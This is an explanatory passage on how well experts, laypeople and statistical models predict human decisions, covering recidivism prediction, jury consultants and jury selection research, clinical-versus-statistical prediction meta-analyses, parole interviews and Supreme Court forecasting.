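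Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no criminal justice experience. Each online participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The average participant was right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. When 20 people judged the same defendant, the majority's prediction was right 67 per cent of the time. They also showed that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions performed nearly the same as COMPAS with its 137 features.

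After each answer, the participants learned whether they had been right and saw their average so far. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues called this an unfair advantage in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They argued that the feedback trained the participants in a way real judges almost never experience, and that the descriptions included only facts known to matter. They wanted the researchers to test the trained participants again on new cases without feedback.

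Lin and colleagues didn't run quite that test, but they did assign participants at random to receive feedback or not. Across four datasets they collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. For comparison they used COMPAS and their own logistic regression, which they had trained on 6,214 other defendants from the same county. These are the results for the Broward County data (the last column follows from the arrest rates):

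| Outcome | Share arrested again | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression | Always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback added two points where the outcomes were evenly split and 23 points where they were lopsided. In the second row, the people without feedback predicted far too many arrests, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the true rate. Those with feedback gradually learned to predict fewer, but over their last ten answers they still did worse than someone who always answered "no" would have. So feedback mainly taught them how common the outcome was. It's less clear that it taught them to tell high-risk people from low-risk people, a skill Lin and colleagues expect to be harder to improve.

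This suggests that simple feedback wouldn't have helped the jury consultants much. They already had the overall balance of verdicts about right, and to predict individual verdicts better they would have needed to learn which answers went with which verdict.

Lin and colleagues also have some evidence on models without local labels. In two of their datasets they used the LSI-R, an established checklist of ten risk factors such as employment and substance use. Participants, the LSI-R and a regression trained on the local cases each ranked the same offenders by risk. In the dataset of people on probation, the half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later went back to prison, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from a random ranking. The figure was 74 per cent for the checklist and 80 per cent for the regression. In the other dataset the three figures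 were 57, 62 and 66 per cent. The checklist therefore had between half and three-quarters of the regression's advantage over participants, without learning from any of the local outcomes. Predicting a verdict without local labels may be harder, because the causes of reoffending probably vary less between counties than the causes of a verdict vary between lawsuits.

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the original data and found that the crowd's predictions were much less well calibrated than those of a logistic regression. Bansak took the crowd's probability to be the share of its 20 members who predicted a new crime. This is a little unfair to the crowd, because if all 20 think a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer "yes" and the share will be 100 per cent. The finding is good evidence against using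 vote shares as probabilities, but weaker evidence that the individuals were overconfident.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the amateurs' good performance in 2018 was probably an artefact of the immediate feedback, since people did considerably worse in later studies without it. This looks too strong for the original dataset, where Lin's participants did only two points worse without feedback. The even split of outcomes and the short list of strong cues probably helped the amateurs at least as much as the feedback did. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several legal commentators have used the 2018 result to argue that statistical tools are no more accurate than ordinary jurors or judges.

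### Pricing experience in labelled cases

Given the complaint about the 273 verdicts, a better contest would vary the number of verdicts and see when the model catches up. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) formally define this measure in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* They designed it for language models, whose scores vary a lot from one outcome to another, but it works for any fixed way of making predictions, including an expert's.

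Let $f$ be the expert, who turns the cues $X$ for each case into a prediction of the outcome $Y$, and let $\ell$ be the penalty for a wrong prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expert's error is the average penalty over the whole population of cases:

$$e_f = E[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Now choose a learning algorithm $a$, such as logistic regression, and let $e_N^a$ be its average error on new cases after training on $N$ randomly drawn labelled cases. The equivalent sample size is the smallest $N$ at which the algorithm does at least as well as the expert:

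$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N^a \le e_f\}$$

$N^*$ is infinite if the algorithm never catches up with the expert, and 1 if a single labelled case is enough, in which case the expert adds nothing the algorithm couldn't get from that one case.

In an invented example, a team has 640 mock jurors with known verdicts. A consultant classifies a random 200 of them from their questionnaires and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent. To find the model's error rate after training on 40 jurors, the team splits the 640 into 16 blocks of 40. It trains the model on one block, tests it on the other 600 jurors, repeats this for each block, and averages the 16 error rates. It does the same for other block sizes.

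| Training jurors | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 42% | 37% | 33% | 29% | 26% | 24% |

The curve crosses 30 per cent at about 67 training jurors, interpolating between 40 and 80. This consultant's experience is therefore equivalent to about 67 labelled jurors for this kind of lawsuit. If the client only wants to classify jurors, and collecting 67 verdicts costs less than hiring the consultant, the client should collect the verdicts.

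The equivalent sample size is quite uncertain, though, because there were only 200 test cases. The consultant's true error could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 36 per cent, and because the model's curve flattens out, that range corresponds to an equivalent sample size of anywhere from about 20 to more than 320. Gao and colleagues show how to calculate a one-sided confidence interval, and anyone who publishes an equivalent sample size should include one.

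The result also depends on the algorithm. A poor one learns slowly and makes the expert look more valuable, which is why Gao and colleagues recommend a demanding benchmark. Their interval assumes that the algorithm's error never rises as the training set grows. This usually seems reasonable, but *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews cases in which more data doesn't help. If the error rises in places, the team should plot the whole curve and not rely on the first crossing. The expert also has to stay fixed, so they can't receive feedback during the test.

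In the jury study, the consultants' error was 31 per cent and the forest's was 18 per cent after training on 273 jurors, so the consultants' equivalent sample size against the forest is probably below 273. Murthy and colleagues could estimate it by retraining the forest on smaller random samples of those jurors. The estimate would be more informative than the gap in error at 273. An equivalent sample size of 200 labelled jurors would mean that the consultants had learned a lot about this kind of case from experience, while 15 would mean they had learned very little.

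### How many experts?

Three consultants sound like three opinions, but experts who tend to agree add less than their number suggests. Suppose that $n$ raters each have judgments with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of them correlate at $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)\rho]/n$. An average of $m$ independent raters has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

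$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The jury consultants agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76. For binary judgments, kappa is roughly equal to the correlation between raters when they use each category about equally often. Three raters correlated at 0.76 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.76), or about 1.2 independent raters. Adding more such raters would hardly help, since the formula never exceeds 1/0.76, or about 1.3. Dooskin's 15 web-testing experts, who correlated at 0.54, are equivalent to about 1.8 independent raters.

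Some of the consultants' agreement must come from being right about the same jurors, which is not a flaw. But their majority vote correlated with the true verdicts at only about 0.37, so adjusting for shared accuracy lowers the correlation between consultants only to about 0.72. The three are still equivalent to about 1.2 independent consultants, so their majority vote was only slightly less noisy than one consultant's opinion.

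Three consultants are also a tiny sample of a profession with hundreds of members. If a share $s$ of all consultants could beat the forest, the chance that three picked at random would all lose is $(1-s)^3$. Even if $s$ were 63 per cent, this would happen about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three defeats therefore only rule out that more than about 63 per cent of consultants are better than the forest. Lowering that limit to 20 per cent would take 14 defeats out of 14, and lowering it to 10 per cent would take 29 out of 29. These figures assume that the consultants are a random sample of the profession, and people who volunteer for a test of their skill are unlikely to be.

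Each expert also has to judge enough cases to get a meaningful score. Bansak reports that individual accuracy in the 2018 recidivism study ran from 38 to 80 per cent, but each person judged only 50 defendants. If all 400 participants had been exactly 62 per cent accurate in the long run, luck alone would have produced scores from a little over 40 per cent to a little over 80. The best scorer would therefore very likely do worse on the next 50 cases.

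### How many test cases?

In a paired comparison, the number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often the two sides disagree about who is right. Let $g$ be the gap in accuracy and $D$ the share of cases that exactly one side gets right. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the team needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,D}{g^2}$$

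cases, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard tables for those two percentages. In the jury study, $D$ was 0.18 for the forest against the consultants and 0.25 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. With $D$ between 0.20 and 0.25, a gap of 10 points takes roughly 160 to 200 test cases, and a gap of 5 points takes roughly 630 to 790. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

The 137 test jurors were enough to reliably detect a gap of 11 or 12 points, about the gap the forest achieved. If the true gap had been 5 points, the study would probably not have detected it. A study of this size that finds no difference between experts and a model is therefore only weak evidence that they are equally good.

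Having the consultants and the model judge the same jurors greatly reduces the number of jurors needed. With separate sets, detecting a difference between 80 and 70 per cent accuracy would have taken about 290 jurors for each side. Showing that experts beat the majority-class rule takes more cases. $D$ was 0.40 for the consultants against the rule, so detecting a 10-point advantage would take more than 300.

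A better jury study might therefore use 600 test jurors and 30 consultants who each classify 100 of them. Five consultants would then classify each juror independently, and none would need more than a day or two. The analysis should resample consultants as well as jurors, because both are samples from larger groups. Lawsuits are also a sample, and the January study is weakest here because it used only one wrongful-termination case. Drawing the 600 jurors from six different suits would do more to show whether the models' advantage is general than adding any number of jurors to that one case.

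## What did earlier tests of jury selection find?

Researchers had tested jury selection in several ways before 2026, and neither lawyers nor social scientists did very well. The best-known test solved the problem that a struck juror normally goes home without giving a verdict.

### Asking the struck jurors to stay

Zeisel and Diamond (1978), in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, studied 12 criminal trials at the federal court in Chicago, with charges ranging from draft evasion to extortion by a politician. In each trial the judge asked the people the lawyers had struck to watch the whole case from the front row of the public seats as a "shadow jury". At the end they voted by secret ballot, before deliberating. 85 struck jurors took part. For ten of the trials, the researchers also learned how the real jury had split on its first vote. To keep struck jurors from resenting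 the side that had removed them, the lawyers handed in written lists and the judge read out the names without saying who had struck them.

This let Zeisel and Diamond score each lawyer's strikes. A good strike removes someone who would have voted for the other side. They imagined a standard pool of 28 people: the 12 who end up on the jury, the six the prosecution could strike and the ten the defence could strike. A lawyer scores 0 if the strikes don't change the share of people in the pool who would vote guilty, +100 for the best possible strikes and −100 for the worst possible strikes.

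They illustrate the calculation with the trial of a couple accused of filling out false tax forms for their neighbours:

1. About 79 per cent of the jurors with known or estimated votes would have convicted, which makes 22.2 guilty voters and 5.8 not-guilty voters in a pool of 28.
2. The prosecutor struck five people. Four of them joined the shadow jury, and they split one guilty to three not guilty. The fifth declined, so the researchers divided the missing vote in the same ratio, giving 1.25 guilty and 3.75 not guilty.
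3. That leaves 20.95 guilty voters among 23 people, or 91.1 per cent.
4. The prosecutor raised the guilty share by 12.1 points, and perfect strikes would have raised it by 21. The score is 12.1 / 21, or +58.

This prosecutor did well, but over the 12 trials prosecutors averaged −0.5, with individual scores from −61 to +62. Defence lawyers averaged +17.0, with scores from −62 to +48. Zeisel and Diamond concluded that the lawyers' collective performance was "not impressive" and highly erratic.

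### How good is a score of +17?

A critique by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found that lawyers who strike people at random do not score zero on average, though they should. With 22 guilty voters in a pool of 28, the average score is −21.1 for a prosecutor who makes six random strikes and +9.0 for a defence lawyer who makes ten.

This happens because of how the score is scaled. In that pool, a prosecutor's strikes can lower the guilty share by at most 6 points or raise it by at most 21, and the score counts these limits as −100 and +100. Random strikes will most often remove five guilty voters and one not-guilty voter, which lowers the guilty share by only about one point but scores −22.

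The Federal Judicial Center warned against comparing its figures directly with the lawyers' averages, because the benchmark changes with the make-up of the pool. Across the whole study, about 63 per cent of jurors voted guilty, and the lawyers used far fewer strikes than they were allowed, about three per trial for the prosecution and five for the defence. As a rough adjustment, in a pool with 18 guilty voters out of 28, a prosecutor who made that many strikes at random would score about −5, and a defence lawyer about +4.

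| | Prosecutors | Defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the 12 trials | −0.5 | +17.0 |
| Random strikes, all used, 22 of 28 would convict | −21.1 | +9.0 |
| Random strikes, typical number, 18 of 28 would convict | about −5 | about +4 |

By this measure both groups did a little better than chance, the defence lawyers by perhaps 13 points. But the standard errors of the two averages are roughly 13 and 10 points, so 12 trials are too few to show whether the lawyers in either group had any skill or did no better than people striking jurors at random.

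The lawyers also had very little information about the jurors. The judges did the questioning, and mostly asked about addresses, jobs, families and any connection with the case. Federal judges at the time reported that voir dire usually took less than half an hour. Zeisel and Diamond blamed the poor scores partly on this limited questioning and argued for more. But more questions would only help if people answered honestly, and jurors in the trial of the "Camden 28", a group of antiwar activists, often gave interviewers quite different answers after the trial than they had given in court.

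### Did the strikes change any verdicts?

Zeisel and Diamond also estimated what would have happened without peremptory strikes. They took the first 12 people seated whom the judge hadn't removed for cause, estimated how that group would have voted on a first ballot, and converted that vote into a probability of conviction. They based the conversion on interviews with jurors from 225 earlier trials, in which the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won.

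In seven of the 12 trials, the strikes moved the chance of conviction by 8 percentage points or less. In the other five, they lowered it by between 13 and 72 points. The largest change was in the trial of the politician, where the jury without strikes had an estimated 84 per cent chance of convicting and the real jury had 12 per cent. The real jury acquitted, and the judge called the verdict "without merit".

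That 84 per cent is very uncertain. Six of the 12 people on the reconstructed jury had also sat on the real one, which split four guilty to eight not guilty on its first ballot. The researchers didn't know who had cast the four guilty votes, so they assumed that two came from these six people. They counted the other six, all of whom the lawyers had struck, as guilty votes, although two of them had declined to take part. If the six real jurors had cast all four guilty votes, the reconstructed jury would have had ten guilty votes on its first ballot and about a 94 per cent chance of convicting. If they had cast none, it would have had six guilty votes and about a 42 per cent chance. In that second case, if the two people who declined would also have voted to acquit, the chance would have been about 12 per cent, the same as for the real jury.

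The Federal Judicial Center made a similar criticism of several of the cases. It also pointed out that random strikes will sometimes change a verdict too. Removing any five or ten people changes who sits on the jury, which can be enough to change the outcome of a close case. So lawyers may well be right that they win some trials during jury selection, even if they can't tell which jurors are against them.

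### Lawyers' instincts against surveys

To study how lawyers decide whom to strike, Penrod (1980), in *Practicing Attorneys' Jury Selection Strategies*, gave profiles of imaginary jurors to 19 Boston lawyers, who had tried an average of 96 jury cases each. Each profile had a photograph and details such as age, occupation, neighbourhood and politics, 11 characteristics in all. After reading a transcript of a murder or rape case, the lawyers rated each juror's likely bias on a seven-point scale. They agreed with one another to some extent, and they consistently based their ratings on only one or two of the characteristics.

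Using one or two cues isn't a mistake in itself, since a single good question can predict quite well. It does mean that everything depends on choosing the right ones, and lawyers seem not to have known which those were. Hastie (1991), in *Is Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire an Effective Procedure*, reviewed the tests of lawyers' judgments and found that they disagreed substantially about what information to rely on and which jurors to choose, and that their accuracy was consistently low. (One practitioner in the 1970s had claimed to predict a juror's behaviour correctly eleven times out of twelve from voir dire alone.)

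Hastie was nearly as unimpressed by statistical models. Even the best of them predicted jurors' verdicts only slightly more accurately than lawyers did, a much smaller advantage than the random forest had over the consultants in the January 2026 study. The predictors that worked were usually obvious background characteristics that a lawyer could have spotted without a survey.

An experiment published by Irwin Horowitz in 1980 helps to explain why results vary so much. He recruited 48 law students to act as defence lawyers and trained half in conventional selection by intuition and experience, and half in a systematic method based on statistical relationships between jurors' characteristics and their verdicts. Each student worked on one of four criminal cases, questioned mock jurors and picked those they thought most likely to acquit. The 69 mock jurors then heard the case on audiotape and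 judged the defendant.

The systematic method did better when its statistical relationships were strong and the conventional method when they were weak or absent, with no overall difference between them. If a relationship is mostly noise in the survey, following it will mislead people, while intuition at least leaves them free to react to the prospective juror in front of them. The experiment was small, with about six participants for each combination of method and case, and they were students rather than lawyers. Even so, it suggests that whether a survey is worth buying depends on the case.

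Diamond, in a 1990 article also called *Scientific Jury Selection*, reported that nobody had found a way to tell in advance which cases those were. She wrote that the method had modest success and made lawyers and their clients feel more confident, and she advised lawyers to be wary when hiring consultants. Research had also found no profile of a good juror for the prosecution, the plaintiff or the defence that held across cases.

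### Demographic facts are weak predictors

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, about two-thirds of them using mock juries. Race, sex, education and social class had weak and inconsistent relationships with the verdicts that individual jurors preferred, which makes the failure to find a general profile less surprising.

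Personality did slightly better. Devine and colleagues cite a 1993 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, which covered 20 studies of authoritarianism. Its correlation with jurors' verdicts was 0.11 for the general trait and 0.19 for a version specific to legal matters. Such numbers are easier to judge as accuracy. If half of all jurors favour conviction, and a lawyer predicts a guilty vote from everyone in the more authoritarian half, the share of correct predictions is

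$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.11 gives about 56 per cent and 0.19 gives about 60 per cent, when tossing a coin would give 50.

Evidence matters far more than who is on the jury. In the experiments that Devine and colleagues reviewed, switching from weak to strong evidence changed the conviction rate by 24 to 70 percentage points. In one study of real civil trials, plaintiffs won damages in 85 per cent of the cases where the judge thought the evidence favoured them, 62 per cent of evenly balanced ones, and 37 per cent of those where it favoured the defence.

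Demographic facts can matter in particular combinations, which partly explains why their average effects are so small. Race is the clearest example. In one mock trial, jurors on mostly white juries were more likely than those on mostly Black juries to vote to convict a Black defendant when the evidence was weak, but jurors on mostly Black juries were harsher when the evidence was strong. A study that averages over both situations could easily find no effect. To use this pattern, a lawyer would need to know how strong the evidence will look to the jury, and striking people for their race is illegal.

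Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, found somewhat clearer effects in surveys of jurors, judges and lawyers from real felony trials in Los Angeles, Maricopa County in Arizona, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Jurors with higher incomes and more religious jurors leaned towards the prosecution, and Black jurors leaned towards the defence. But a prosecutor would have to replace four Black jurors out of 12 with jurors of other races, or raise every juror's income by about 40 per cent, to reduce acquittals as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the evidence would.

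The surveys also asked lawyers how satisfied they were with the jury, which gives evidence of what they believe about jurors. Lehmann and Smith used only answers given before the verdict. Prosecutors were happier with richer juries and defence lawyers with poorer ones, so both sides were right about income. Defence lawyers also liked having more women on the jury, although women leaned slightly towards the prosecution before deliberating. Lehmann and Smith count this as a mistake, but it isn't clearly one, because juries with more women were, if anything, slightly more lenient to defendants in their final verdicts.

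### Why attitudes to the case do better

An occupation or an age can affect a verdict only by way of something closer to the decision, such as what a person thinks of employers or the police. Each step in that chain is loose, and the looseness multiplies. Suppose that age correlates at 0.3 with distrust of employers, that distrust correlates at 0.4 with finding for a sacked worker, and that age has no other influence on the verdict. The correlation between age and verdict is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. By the formula above, asking about employers would give 70 per cent accuracy, and asking about age would give 56. (These correlations are invented.)

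A juror's background can be a poor guide to their vote. In the Harrisburg Seven trial, according to Zeisel and Diamond, a mother of four conscientious objectors held out for convicting the antiwar defendants.

Devine and colleagues found enough research to draw firm conclusions about only one attitude, support for the death penalty. In capital trials, courts usually exclude people who would never impose it, and many studies have found that the remaining jurors are more likely to convict. In one mock-jury experiment, juries selected this way had a conviction rate 19 per cent higher than the others. In another study, researchers sorted people by their opinions about men accused of rape. Juries made up of the people least inclined to assume guilt convicted significantly less often than the rest.

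A general dislike of crime or distrust of courts doesn't predict verdicts as well as a readiness to convict. An article in Criminal Legal News describes research in which a measure of this readiness, called "conviction proneness", predicted jurors' pre-deliberation verdicts better than their confidence in the legal system did. Cynicism towards the defence and racial bias had no significant relationship with those verdicts. Questions closer to the decision itself predict it better, but they explain less about why jurors decide as they do.

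In two conference posters from one research group, whether jurors' characteristics or the features of the case better predicted verdicts depended on the case. Griffin, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Juror Characteristics Predict Verdicts Better Than Case Variables in a Homicide Trial*, had mock jurors consider a woman accused of killing her abusive husband. Jurors who scored higher on hostile sexism saw her as guiltier, and jurors' characteristics predicted verdicts better than the features of the case. Woods and Jacquin (2017), in *Defendant's Social and Economic Status Predict Decisions in a Murder Trial*, studied 1,503 mock jurors in another murder case and found that the defendant's status was the better predictor. These results partly depend on which facts the researchers chose to vary and by how much, so neither poster settles which matters more in general. But attitudes towards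 women are clearly relevant to the first case and would probably help little in predicting verdicts in a tax trial.

This is a reason for consultants to run a new survey for each case and not rely on a stock profile.

### Why counting wins doesn't work

Clients might reasonably ask something simpler, such as whether lawyers with consultants win more often. Each trial has only one jury, so nobody can observe what a different jury would have decided on the same evidence. Comparing trials with and without consultants doesn't solve this, because clients who can afford a consultant can usually afford better lawyers and experts too, and the opponent may also have hired a consultant.

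Randomly assigning consultants to trials would, in principle, solve the problem of rich clients. But if a consultant raised a side's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, a study would need about 3,100 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a 10-point improvement would still take about 770. Few litigants would agree to let chance decide whether they get a consultant. Zeisel and Diamond asked for much less, but both sides consented in only three civil cases, and they had to drop civil trials from the study.

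Jury secrecy removes another source of data. In the 1950s, researchers recorded deliberations in a federal court in Kansas without telling the jurors, and in the controversy that followed, Congress made it a crime to record or listen to a jury deliberating. Ross (2024) writes in *Mock juries, real trials* that studying live criminal deliberations is all but impossible, and that some of the best-known recent research programmes, which have to use indirect methods, have reached opposing conclusions.

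Mock juries are the usual substitute for real ones, but they can give a badly wrong overall conviction rate. In the Chicago experiment, Zeisel and Diamond seated not only the struck jurors but also 109 people chosen at random from those left in the pool, without individual questioning. Of these 109, 80 per cent voted guilty, against 64 per cent of the real and struck jurors combined. Knowing that nobody would go to prison as a result may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since the struck jurors knew the same thing and voted much like the real ones. Going through voir dire may itself make people more careful. Mock juries could still correctly show which jurors are more inclined to convict than others, which is what a consultant has to predict.

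Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded after three decades of such research that the method may have some value, but that the studies were too flawed to settle the question. Researchers could feasibly get better evidence. The Chicago trials produced about seven struck jurors each, so some 40 trials with shadow juries would yield around 300 people with both a lawyer's judgment and a vote. That is a big undertaking, but it's a small fraction of the trials needed to compare wins and losses.

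## How often do formulas beat experts elsewhere?

The evidence on jury selection is thin, but for almost a century researchers have compared formulas with other kinds of experts who predict what people will do. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published the parole outcomes of 3,000 Illinois prisoners. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted the good and bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

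### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Experts usually both collect information, for example by interviewing a patient or reading a file, and combine it into a prediction. Meehl treated these as separate jobs. He called it the clinical method when an expert combines the information in his or her head, and the statistical method when a formula combines it.

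The dispute is only about how to combine information. A formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and an expert can judge a page of test scores by intuition. So when a formula beats an expert, it doesn't follow that test scores are better than interviews, or that the expert noticed nothing useful.

In a 1941 study, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale put about 81 per cent of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatrists' case conference. The hospital's staff also judged the outcomes, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score.

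*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a similar result from cancer medicine. Pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features, then gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

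A consultant could watch a juror answer questions and rate the juror's hostility from 1 to 5, and a formula could use that rating as another cue. The consultant might therefore be a valuable observer even if they are the wrong person to make the final prediction.

### Counting the studies

In 1954 Meehl found about 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians. He scored one for the clinicians, but a later check of its statistics made it a tie, so the formulas had done at least as well in every study. Many more comparisons followed, and by the 1990s there were enough for a large meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000).

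Grove's team looked for studies in English, from the 1920s onwards, that predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human judge and one formula. They found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on outcomes from psychiatric diagnosis and military training to business bankruptcy. For each study they took the median difference in accuracy. They treated a difference as decisive if it was at least as big as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct, and counted anything smaller as a tie. Grove and Meehl give the results:

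| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly better | 8 | 6% |

By this standard, both models in the January 2026 jury study clearly beat the consultants.

In the fuller analysis in 2000, formulas had an average advantage of about 10 per cent. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The table shows the result most favourable to formulas in both ranges. Even with the figures least favourable to them, formulas have about two clear wins for every clear loss.

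Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts reliably win, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little or no difference. Experts also did relatively worse when the information included interviews, which is awkward for anyone who relies on voir dire. (The studies with interviews may have differed from the others in other ways too.)

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years, also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. According to Yu and Kuncel's *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020), a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues extended this finding to hiring and university admissions.

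Yu and Kuncel's own data come from 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates interviewed and tested the candidates, scored each one on seven qualities such as leadership and motivation, and gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the people did their jobs. A formula that gave the seven scores random positive weights, and used the same weights for every candidate, reliably predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the psychologists' overall ratings did.

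### Parole interviewers against three facts

Most of these studies report an average for a group of experts, so it is hard to see what losing to a formula means in practice. Parole in Pennsylvania is a good case because the experts were doing their normal job and their opinions decided who went free.

Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers read the reports on 1,035 prisoners who were up for parole and then met each of them. They rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault, and made a recommendation to the parole board. The board made a final decision in 743 cases. It granted parole in 85 per cent of them and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one.

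A team led by J. Carroll followed the parolees for a year and published the results in 1982. According to Dawes and colleagues, about a quarter of the parolees failed by going back to prison, absconding, committing a crime or breaking the terms of their parole. The interviewers' ratings predicted none of these outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts from the file (the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rule violations in the last year in prison) had a correlation of 0.22.

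The formula wasn't a strong predictor either. Suppose someone uses a predictor to split the parolees into a riskier half and a safer half, and the correlation holds for that split. With a correlation of 0.22, about 35 per cent of the riskier half and 15 per cent of the safer half would fail. With 0.06, the figures would be 28 and 22 per cent. The formula identifies groups with different risks, but most people in its riskier half would not fail.

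One possible problem is that Carroll's team may have fitted the formula to the same parolees it was scored on, which would inflate its correlation. Dawes and colleagues describe a standard correction, where $k$ is the number of cues and $n$ is the number of cases:

$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{R^2 - k/(n-1)}{1 - k/(n-1)}$$

With three cues and about 630 parolees, the correction only lowers the correlation from 0.22 to 0.21. If the team picked the three cues from a longer list, the true figure would be a little lower. But earlier studies based mainly on prior record had reached about 0.30, so it's unlikely that the relationship was entirely due to chance.

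Another possible problem, which also arises with struck jurors, is that prisoners who were denied parole had no chance to fail on it. The interviewers' ratings were therefore tested only on people the interviewers had mostly approved of, which makes the interviewers look worse. But if their ratings followed a bell curve and they turned down exactly the 15 per cent they rated riskiest, the usual correction raises their correlation only from 0.06 to about 0.08.

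The interviewers had some skill at predicting how serious a new crime would be. Among parolees convicted of new offences, their ratings of assault potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the new crime, compared with 0.45 for a yes-or-no record of past heroin use.

### Legal experts and the Supreme Court

Forecasting how a judge will vote is closer to a jury consultant's job than forecasting parole violations is, because the outcome is itself a judgment. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, ran a forecasting contest on every case the US Supreme Court heard in the term that began in October 2002. The forecasts covered whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision and how each of the nine justices would vote. The team published the forecasts for each case before lawyers argued it.

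The statistical model was a set of decision trees built from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used only six facts about a case, which were the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the side appealing had challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. It did not use precedent or the text of any statute. The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor first checked whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and if so, predicted that she would vote to reverse.

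The model was compared with 83 legal experts, 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted one or more cases in their own field and could use any source of information. Most said that the appeals court a case came from and the identities of the two parties were unimportant, although these were three of the model's six cues.

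| 2002 term | Statistical model | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 75.0% right | 59.1% right |
| Individual justices' votes | 66.7% right | 67.9% right |

The model predicted case outcomes clearly better than the experts did, but the two were about equally accurate on individual justices' votes. This is possible because some votes matter much more than others. Suppose the Court reverses by five votes to four. A forecaster who misjudges only the swing justice gets eight votes right but wrongly predicts that the Court affirms. A forecaster who predicts a 9–0 reversal gets only five votes right but gets the outcome right. The experts did worst on O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote, and the model did much better on her. The experts beat the model mainly on the liberal justices.

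The experts were also much better in some areas of law. In eight cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned technical questions of procedure, they predicted every justice's votes better than the model did. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, for example, the question was whether a phrase in a statute stopped a defendant from moving a lawsuit to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The model used only six broad facts about each case, so it could not take into account the wording of the statute, which a lawyer can read.

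The result on outcomes is less certain than the 16-point gap suggests. The experts' 59.1 per cent comes from 171 predictions on 68 cases, and predictions about the same case aren't independent. Martin and colleagues also scored the majority view of each case's experts, which was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21, and evenly split in seven. The p-value is 0.067 if the split cases count as mistakes, and 0.26 if a tie-breaking expert would have been right as often as the rest.

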